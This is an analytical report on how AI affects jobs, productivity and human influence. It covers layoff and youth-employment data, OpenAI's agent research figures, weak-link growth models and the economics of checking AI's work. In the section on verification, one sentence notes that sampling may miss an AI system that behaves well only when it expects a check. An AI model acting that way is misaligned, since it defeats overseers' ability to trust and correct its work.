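Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that US companies attributed to AI. The bank estimates that data centres added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the normal trend over a similar period. Neither number measures displacement well. Companies choose which reason to give for a layoff, and the layoff count leaves out people whom companies never hired. The construction jobs also end when the building is finished.

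Goldman's model estimated a net loss from AI of about 11,000 jobs a month in June, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US jobs per year. Announced AI layoffs vary too much from month to month to show a trend. They numbered 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

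In December the OECD published a survey of more than 8,000 employers. Over the previous year, 11% of those that used AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of those that didn't, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among the AI users that made cuts, 9% called AI an important reason and another 24% called it a minor one. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* (2026) concludes that displacement is not widespread today, but that people early in their careers are at greater risk.

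### Young workers

The most detailed evidence of that risk comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees at the same set of US firms and ranked occupations by how readily language models could take on their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the top two fifths of that ranking and grew by about 10% in the rest.

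If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the second group, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% below 110. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

Several details suggest that AI is causing the job losses. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to get help with them. They also fall on people whose knowledge comes mostly from textbooks, which AI has been trained on, while experienced workers with practical knowledge have gained jobs. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, which helps explain why the change doesn't show up in layoff counts.

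Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the case is not proven. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar levels of education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data, which over-represent big firms, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, argued that an earlier version of the study had misread the decline as a first sign of AI displacement. Higher interest rates, which discourage hiring, are an obvious alternative explanation, but they probably can't account for the whole gap, because it has kept widening long after rates peaked.

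Results from other countries are mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (2026) found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics. The Canadian finding weakens the AI explanation more than the French one does, because a general slump in hiring would produce much the same result. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but they do not yet show a general pattern.

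### Where change is fast

User counts have grown much faster. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. But someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a user, so these numbers show how many people AI can reach, not how much work it does for them.

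OpenAI's figures on its own research come closer to measuring displacement, because they track completed work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents finish a task from a researcher without further help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users.

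The company warned, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also notes, that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If people learned to delegate only what agents do well, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. It could also fall if people delegated harder work.

OpenAI has quickly changed how it works. In June, agents did less work than its human researchers. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

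People still supply most of the ideas behind new AI models. Researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with an AI tool. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

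OpenAI's record supports both sides. Its staff reorganised their work in months rather than decades, as critics of the slow view say AI allows. But few organisations are so well placed to do this. OpenAI's work is digital, its employees understand the tools, and a failed experiment rarely injures anyone. With a success rate of 46%, people also have to check everything, because they can't know beforehand which tasks will go wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor had called this the gap between capability and reliability.

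Faster work doesn't always produce faster discovery. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August 2026, discovery had clearly sped up in mathematics and in finding security flaws in software. It found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish.

### Why wide use can have small effects

The total effect of AI depends on how many working hours it touches and how much it improves them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study behind these figures put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that each of those hours became about 25% more productive:

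gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × improvement per hour

If the share of hours rose to 20% with the same improvement, productivity would be 5% higher. Spread over five years, this would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would be a major economic event, but ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it in any single quarter.

Some of the time saved also never becomes output. Eurozone workers whose output did not rise with AI most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting its work. The slowest step, or weak link, can limit the whole job. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a week for the client to sign. The OECD estimates that today's level of adoption could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, but only if firms reorganise and invest further.

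Averages can also hide severe losses in small groups. Employment in American call centres is 39% below its previous trend, according to Goldman Sachs. Across occupations in the United States, Canada and France, however, the bank found that an extra 10% of exposure to AI was associated with only 0.1 percentage points less employment growth a year.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing in advance which observations would change one's mind. They name two that would undermine forecasts of slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. The last row of the table uses these two observations. The other thresholds are rough because the two sides have not agreed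 on any.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Would favour decades | Would favour a few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces using AI | 25.0% | Levels off at about a third, mostly for isolated tasks | Passes half, with new AI-based firms taking customers from old ones |
| US employees using AI daily | 16% | Stays below a quarter | Passes half |
| Growth in US output per hour | 2.1% a year | Stays between 1% and 3% | Above 4% for two years |
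| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 | 19% | Stops widening, or shrinks | Keeps widening and reaches workers in their thirties |
| AI's effect on employment, 2026–28 | Executives forecast −0.7% in total | Close to the forecast | Several times larger |
| AI research by AI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Progress stalls on longer tasks | Projects of several weeks, or over half of all research |

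The measure in the last row could change long before the others. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that such a system existed and still expect factories and hospitals to take decades to change. Their view would be seriously weakened only if productivity and employment also changed soon afterward. The fast view would lose much of its support if AI came to do most research at the leading companies but the rest of the economy had barely changed by the end of 2028.

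Other news shouldn't count for much as evidence. More AI users or more solved conjectures would fit either view. So would another month of layoffs that companies blame on AI, unless hiring and total employment also changed.

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs has found that companies tend to save layoffs from automation for downturns, and the bank thinks AI could displace about one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, though unemployment was still only 4%. If a downturn came and companies did not rehire when sales recovered, some of the displacement missing from the 2026 figures would turn out to have been postponed.

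## Whether displacement would ever be complete

Companies can still make the layoffs they have postponed, but some human work might never disappear. One reason is that most products depend on many tasks, and doing some of them perfectly can't make up for failing at another. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. Economists call a task that can hold back everything else a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to argue that AI could eventually speed up growth a great deal, but that this would happen slowly because the tasks people still had to do would limit output.

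### How weak links limit output

Jones and Tonetti add up the economy's tasks with this formula:

output = Z × (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, αᵢ is the task's importance, and Z is general productivity. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes tasks poor substitutes, just as extra windscreens can't make up for missing engines in a car factory.

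At an elasticity of one half, tasks behave like steps that follow one another. Suppose a company needs 100 hours to complete an order, including 2 hours of programming. If programming became instant, each order would take 98 hours, and the company could complete 100 ÷ 98, or about 1.02, times as many orders. In general, making tasks that account for a share s of output free and unlimited multiplies output by:

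1 ÷ (1 − s)

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Doing the same for half of the economy would double output. Doing it for 99% would raise output 100-fold, and half of that gain would come from the step from 98% to 99%.

For other elasticities, the multiplier is (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), and the results vary enormously:

| Share made free and unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
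|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With an elasticity of 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their March draft, based on a review of studies that measured how well machines substitute for workers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a similar calculation that Jones published in the summer, in which replacing all cognitive work, taken as half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

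The history of computers is evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing power became so plentiful that its price fell faster than its use grew. But these figures predate most of the spending on AI data centres.

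The formula also assumes that everyone who used to do the automated tasks stays idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, automating half of the economy at an elasticity of one half would multiply output by four instead of two. The smaller numbers are therefore more realistic for the first years after a sudden advance than for the long run.

### What automation has done since 1950

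Jones and Tonetti also used the model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They had an AI research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

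If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of later productivity growth (the growth in output that additional workers and equipment don't explain) would not have happened. For example, a much faster adding machine would have done little for an office where people still typed and filed by hand.

The finding depends on the AI tool's judgements. If automation had gone half as fast as the tool estimated, the lead in machines' rate of improvement would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a January draft, which put the lost growth at essentially 100%, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the "weak link" in their results.

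### Two simulated futures

In the simulations, automation helps researchers produce new ideas, which allow more automation. This speeds up growth, but the remaining human tasks hold it back. One simulation continues the pattern of US business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) projects that, if past patterns continue, growth will rise from 2.0% to 3.0% a year over several decades, by which time incomes will be 38% above their old trend. These figures are from the latest full set, in slides for a talk in May. The January draft put incomes 19% above trend by 2060, and the March draft put them 13% above.

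If all machines improve like computers, growth starts at 4.7% a year and reaches 13.0%. Bayesian Investor, a blog that reviewed the paper in July, dates the 13% to 2040. In the March draft, growth reached nearly 10% by 2040, and incomes became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Incomes can't be infinite in a real economy, so that date only marks where the model breaks down. The starting rate is more than twice the average US growth rate of the past 150 years, so the early dates look too soon.

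In the March draft, the long run depends on what happens to the last few tasks:

| Tasks that machines can eventually do | Labour share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All but about 3% | Rises to 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| Nearly all, with people always keeping a few | Stays at about 63% | Rises slowly towards 19% a year if the past pattern continues |
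| All | Falls to zero | Explodes |

The top row is the opposite of Restrepo's result, in which the labour share falls to zero. Machines would produce so much that their products cost almost nothing, and people would spend their money on the few things that only other people could provide. Governments could still raise most of their revenue by taxing wages, and workers could still bargain by striking. Much of the argument for gradual disempowerment would then fail, because the economy and the state would still depend on people.

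Nobody can tell from today's economy which row applies. If the past pattern continues, all three futures look almost the same for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. But the top row applies only if people keep tasks like these forever, which is a much stronger claim.

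### Whether AI could remove the last links quickly

The slow simulation is close to a tipping point. In the middle row of the table, the growth rate eventually settles at:

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. With the March draft's value of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, growth would settle at 19% a year. At 0.90 it would settle at 9%, and at 1 or above it would never settle, as in the fast simulation, where Φ is about 2. Small errors in measuring the past could therefore completely change the forecast for the distant future, although growth would take decades to speed up if Φ were slightly above 1.

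Critics doubt that the past is the right guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a growth economist would have recognised the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. If machines could do everything on a building site except the wiring, whoever automated wiring would make a fortune. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey adds that AI may make research more productive, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti take as fixed.

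Coey was responding to the January draft. The fast simulation in the March draft lets machines improve much more quickly, which partly answers the objection, but it still doesn't direct research at the bottlenecks. How much that matters depends on why a task is hard to automate. Money can help where the obstacle is technical, such as building a better robot hand, but not where parents don't want a machine to look after their toddler. Even technical progress can be slow, as it was with self-driving cars.

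Bayesian Investor accepts the weak-links argument but expects humans to stop being weak links soon. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much work, so they couldn't show a break in the trend. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to the question of when robots will match a typical worker.

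The progress of 2026 makes this more believable for office work than for physical work. AI can now do many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but no robot has yet been shown to match an electrician in an unfamiliar building. The blog argues that progress in robotics depends mainly on ordinary hardware engineering. This may be true, but developers would also have to test robots in homes and on building sites, where mistakes can injure people.

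Other economic models also allow a growth explosion when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the explosion comes from data, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do, helps them take on new ones and doesn't wear out. The paper also finds that, in the short run, machines may quickly take over a few data-rich industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Poor substitution therefore doesn't guarantee that people keep any tasks, and the speed of automation matters just as much.

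Growth can also be limited by weak links other than human labour. Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and slow political change, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be a limit after 2030. A shortage of electricity could hold growth down for decades without creating jobs, except perhaps in building power stations until machines could do that too.

A partly automated economy also carries risks. In the published summary of the essay behind the talk, Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. Most of an economy's links must improve before it grows much faster, but an attacker using AI to break into the financial system would need to damage only one.

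### Jobs, income and influence

If people keep doing some tasks, they could keep their jobs, income or influence, but not necessarily all three. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them than before and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading makes the rest of their time more valuable. Jones expects ride-hailing drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car takes over all of their tasks.

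Three kinds of work seem most likely to last: checking what AI does and answering for the results, services that people want other people to provide, and tasks that aren't worth the computing power to automate. These would leave people in very different positions.

### Checking and answering for results

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that checking AI's work is the ultimate bottleneck. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. A person can check the output of the first popular uses of AI (chat, pictures and short pieces of code) in seconds, but checking a month of work by a team of agents takes far longer.

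The paper sorts work by these two costs:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does it safely | AI does it, and hidden errors build up |
| Hard to automate | People do it, and others can judge the result | People do it from experience that is hard to put into words |

In the model, an agent's work adds to the economy's useful capacity only if someone can verify it:

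useful work on measurable tasks = human work + (verifiable share × AI work)

Suppose people do 10 hours of such work and agents do 1,000, of which people can verify 100. Counting only the agent work that people can verify, the total is 110 hours. The total stays at 110 if the agents' output grows to 10,000 hours but people can still verify only 100. Catalini and colleagues therefore reject Restrepo's conclusion that people "won't be missed".

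The model is too strict in counting all unchecked work as useless. A factory can test a sample of its bolts and sell the rest, and a company could sample its AI agents' work in the same way. Sampling is good at catching frequent small errors but much worse at catching rare disastrous ones, or an AI system that behaves well when it expects a check. The model's argument is therefore strongest where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

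Some checking can also be automated, as Catalini and colleagues accept. They reclassify checking as ordinary machine work once a measurable test can do it, so it is partly true by definition that people keep the checking that machines can't do. That remainder may be small. With the Riemann hypothesis, for example, software checked the proof and people mainly had to confirm the formal statement. Few fields have such exact standards, though. Without them, using one AI system to check another can create false confidence, because both may have learned to miss the same errors.

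Checking AI's work would probably preserve few jobs. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to adopt a "sandwich" in which people set the goal, machines do the work and a group of experts checks it. They expect this group to shrink because its members record what they know to train AI, while companies stop hiring the beginners who would have become the next experts. The gap in employment among young American workers in AI-exposed occupations fits this prediction. Simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience, but only if someone pays for it.

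The experts who remained could earn a lot, but much of the income from taking responsibility for results might go to owners of capital. Suppose a bridge designed by AI could cause $200 million of damage if it failed. An engineer can approve the design but can't pay for the damage, so the customer also needs an insurer or a large company. Absorbing such losses requires wealth more than work, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies' value to depend increasingly on their ability to do it.

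Checking AI's work gives people the best chance of keeping influence, because a person who can reject a result has some control over what AI does. But a company can gain by skipping the check while others bear the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "hollow economy", where output soars but much of it no longer serves what people wanted. They propose making companies liable for the harm that unchecked systems cause, which would give employers a reason to listen when a checker rejects a result.

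### Supervision in more than 20 companies

Workers have already begun to move from doing tasks to supervising them. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing as part of a working group at MIT. They interviewed developers of AI tools and the managers and workers who used them. In some companies, customer service staff who used to talk to customers now supervise a chatbot's conversations.

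Most of the tools did one of three things. Some sped up simple tasks that kept staff from more valuable work. Some predicted what a company's experts in different fields would say, so that staff didn't have to consult each of them. Others helped beginners perform as if they had more experience. The last two uses could save time but also give junior staff fewer chances to learn from senior ones.

Supervision can be a good job or a bad one. Armstrong and Shah write that operators in nuclear power and aerospace usually have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less. They see a similar range emerging with AI, where some staff do the tedious work of reviewing machine-written text and others interpret difficult results and fix problems. The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and it concludes that employers have a lot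 of freedom to decide which kind of job to create.

This is useful evidence about how work changes, but it can't show how many jobs will last. The companies were mostly large and at an early stage with AI, and they don't represent the whole economy. The researchers studied the quality of jobs more than the number. Google helped fund the project, and companies that take part in such studies may be more willing than others to involve their staff.

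Supervisors can also lose influence without losing their jobs. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. A supervisor who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each, and mostly serves to take the blame if something goes wrong.

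An employer may have good reason to let people make the final decision even if AI predicts better. Catalini and colleagues cite a model by Susan Athey and co-authors in which workers stop looking for useful information once an AI system makes most of the decisions. If a loan officer notices things about borrowers that never reach the bank's records, the bank may do better by leaving the decision to the officer. People would then keep real authority, but only as long as they know something the AI doesn't.

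### Services people want from people

People may still prefer a human teacher, nurse, priest or athlete even when machines can do the same tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect value to remain in human connection and status, and Jones suggests that societies may choose to value experiences that involve people. Listeners also say they prefer music made by humans, although many of them can't tell it from machine-made music by ear.

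These services could support a very large number of jobs, because each hour of company or care takes an hour of somebody's time. How well those jobs would pay is less certain. Economists have long noticed that wages rise even in jobs where productivity hardly changes, an effect named after William Baumol. A kindergarten teacher looks after roughly as many children as a generation ago but earns more, partly because schools compete for staff with employers who can pay more. If AI took over the jobs those employers offer, schools would face less competition, and former office workers might apply to become teachers. Pay would keep rising only if parents' demand for human teachers grew faster than the number of people willing to teach.

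For labour to keep its share of income, spending on human services would have to grow as fast as the whole economy. Suppose people spend 30 of every 100 they earn on such services, and machines produce everything else. If the economy then grows tenfold while spending on human services only doubles, carers and performers as a group earn twice as much, but labour's share falls from 30% to 6%. Customers also need an income, and if most of it came from owning AI companies, many workers would depend on serving a small number of rich people.

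Personal service has rarely brought much political power. Domestic service was one of Britain's largest occupations before the First World War, but most servants were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections, and employers controlled much of their daily lives. Modern nurses and teachers have more influence, partly because they can vote and belong to unions, and because a strike in schools or hospitals quickly affects millions of people. They could use that influence to bargain over pay and conditions, and perhaps over public policy. Unless the government acted on their behalf, though, it would give them little control over AI companies that did not need their services.

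Some services give the people who provide them influence over others. A judge decides who wins a case, and a teacher helps shape the next generation's values. Keeping humans in these roles would protect human influence even if the roles made up a tiny part of the economy, provided that the people in them didn't simply adopt whatever the AI recommended.

### Work that is not worth the compute

People might also keep jobs that AI could do but that aren't worth the computing power, as in Restrepo's supplementary work. A firm replaces a person with a machine only if the machine delivers more per dollar. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes $100 of computing and equipment, and the person earns $20 an hour, the job is safe for now. But if the machine's cost halves every year, it falls to $12.50 after three years, and the worker has to accept less than $12.50 an hour or lose the job.

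Many jobs could survive this way, but as in Restrepo's model, the cost of having a machine do the same work would cap their pay while the rest of the economy kept growing. A country could therefore have almost full employment and a labour share of income close to zero, so the unemployment rate would be a poor measure of displacement.

This work would give people the least influence. An employer who pays $20 for work that a machine could do for $25 will not grant a raise of more than $5, whatever the workers threaten. A strike across many such jobs at once would be more effective, because employers would have to take computing power from more valuable work to replace everyone.
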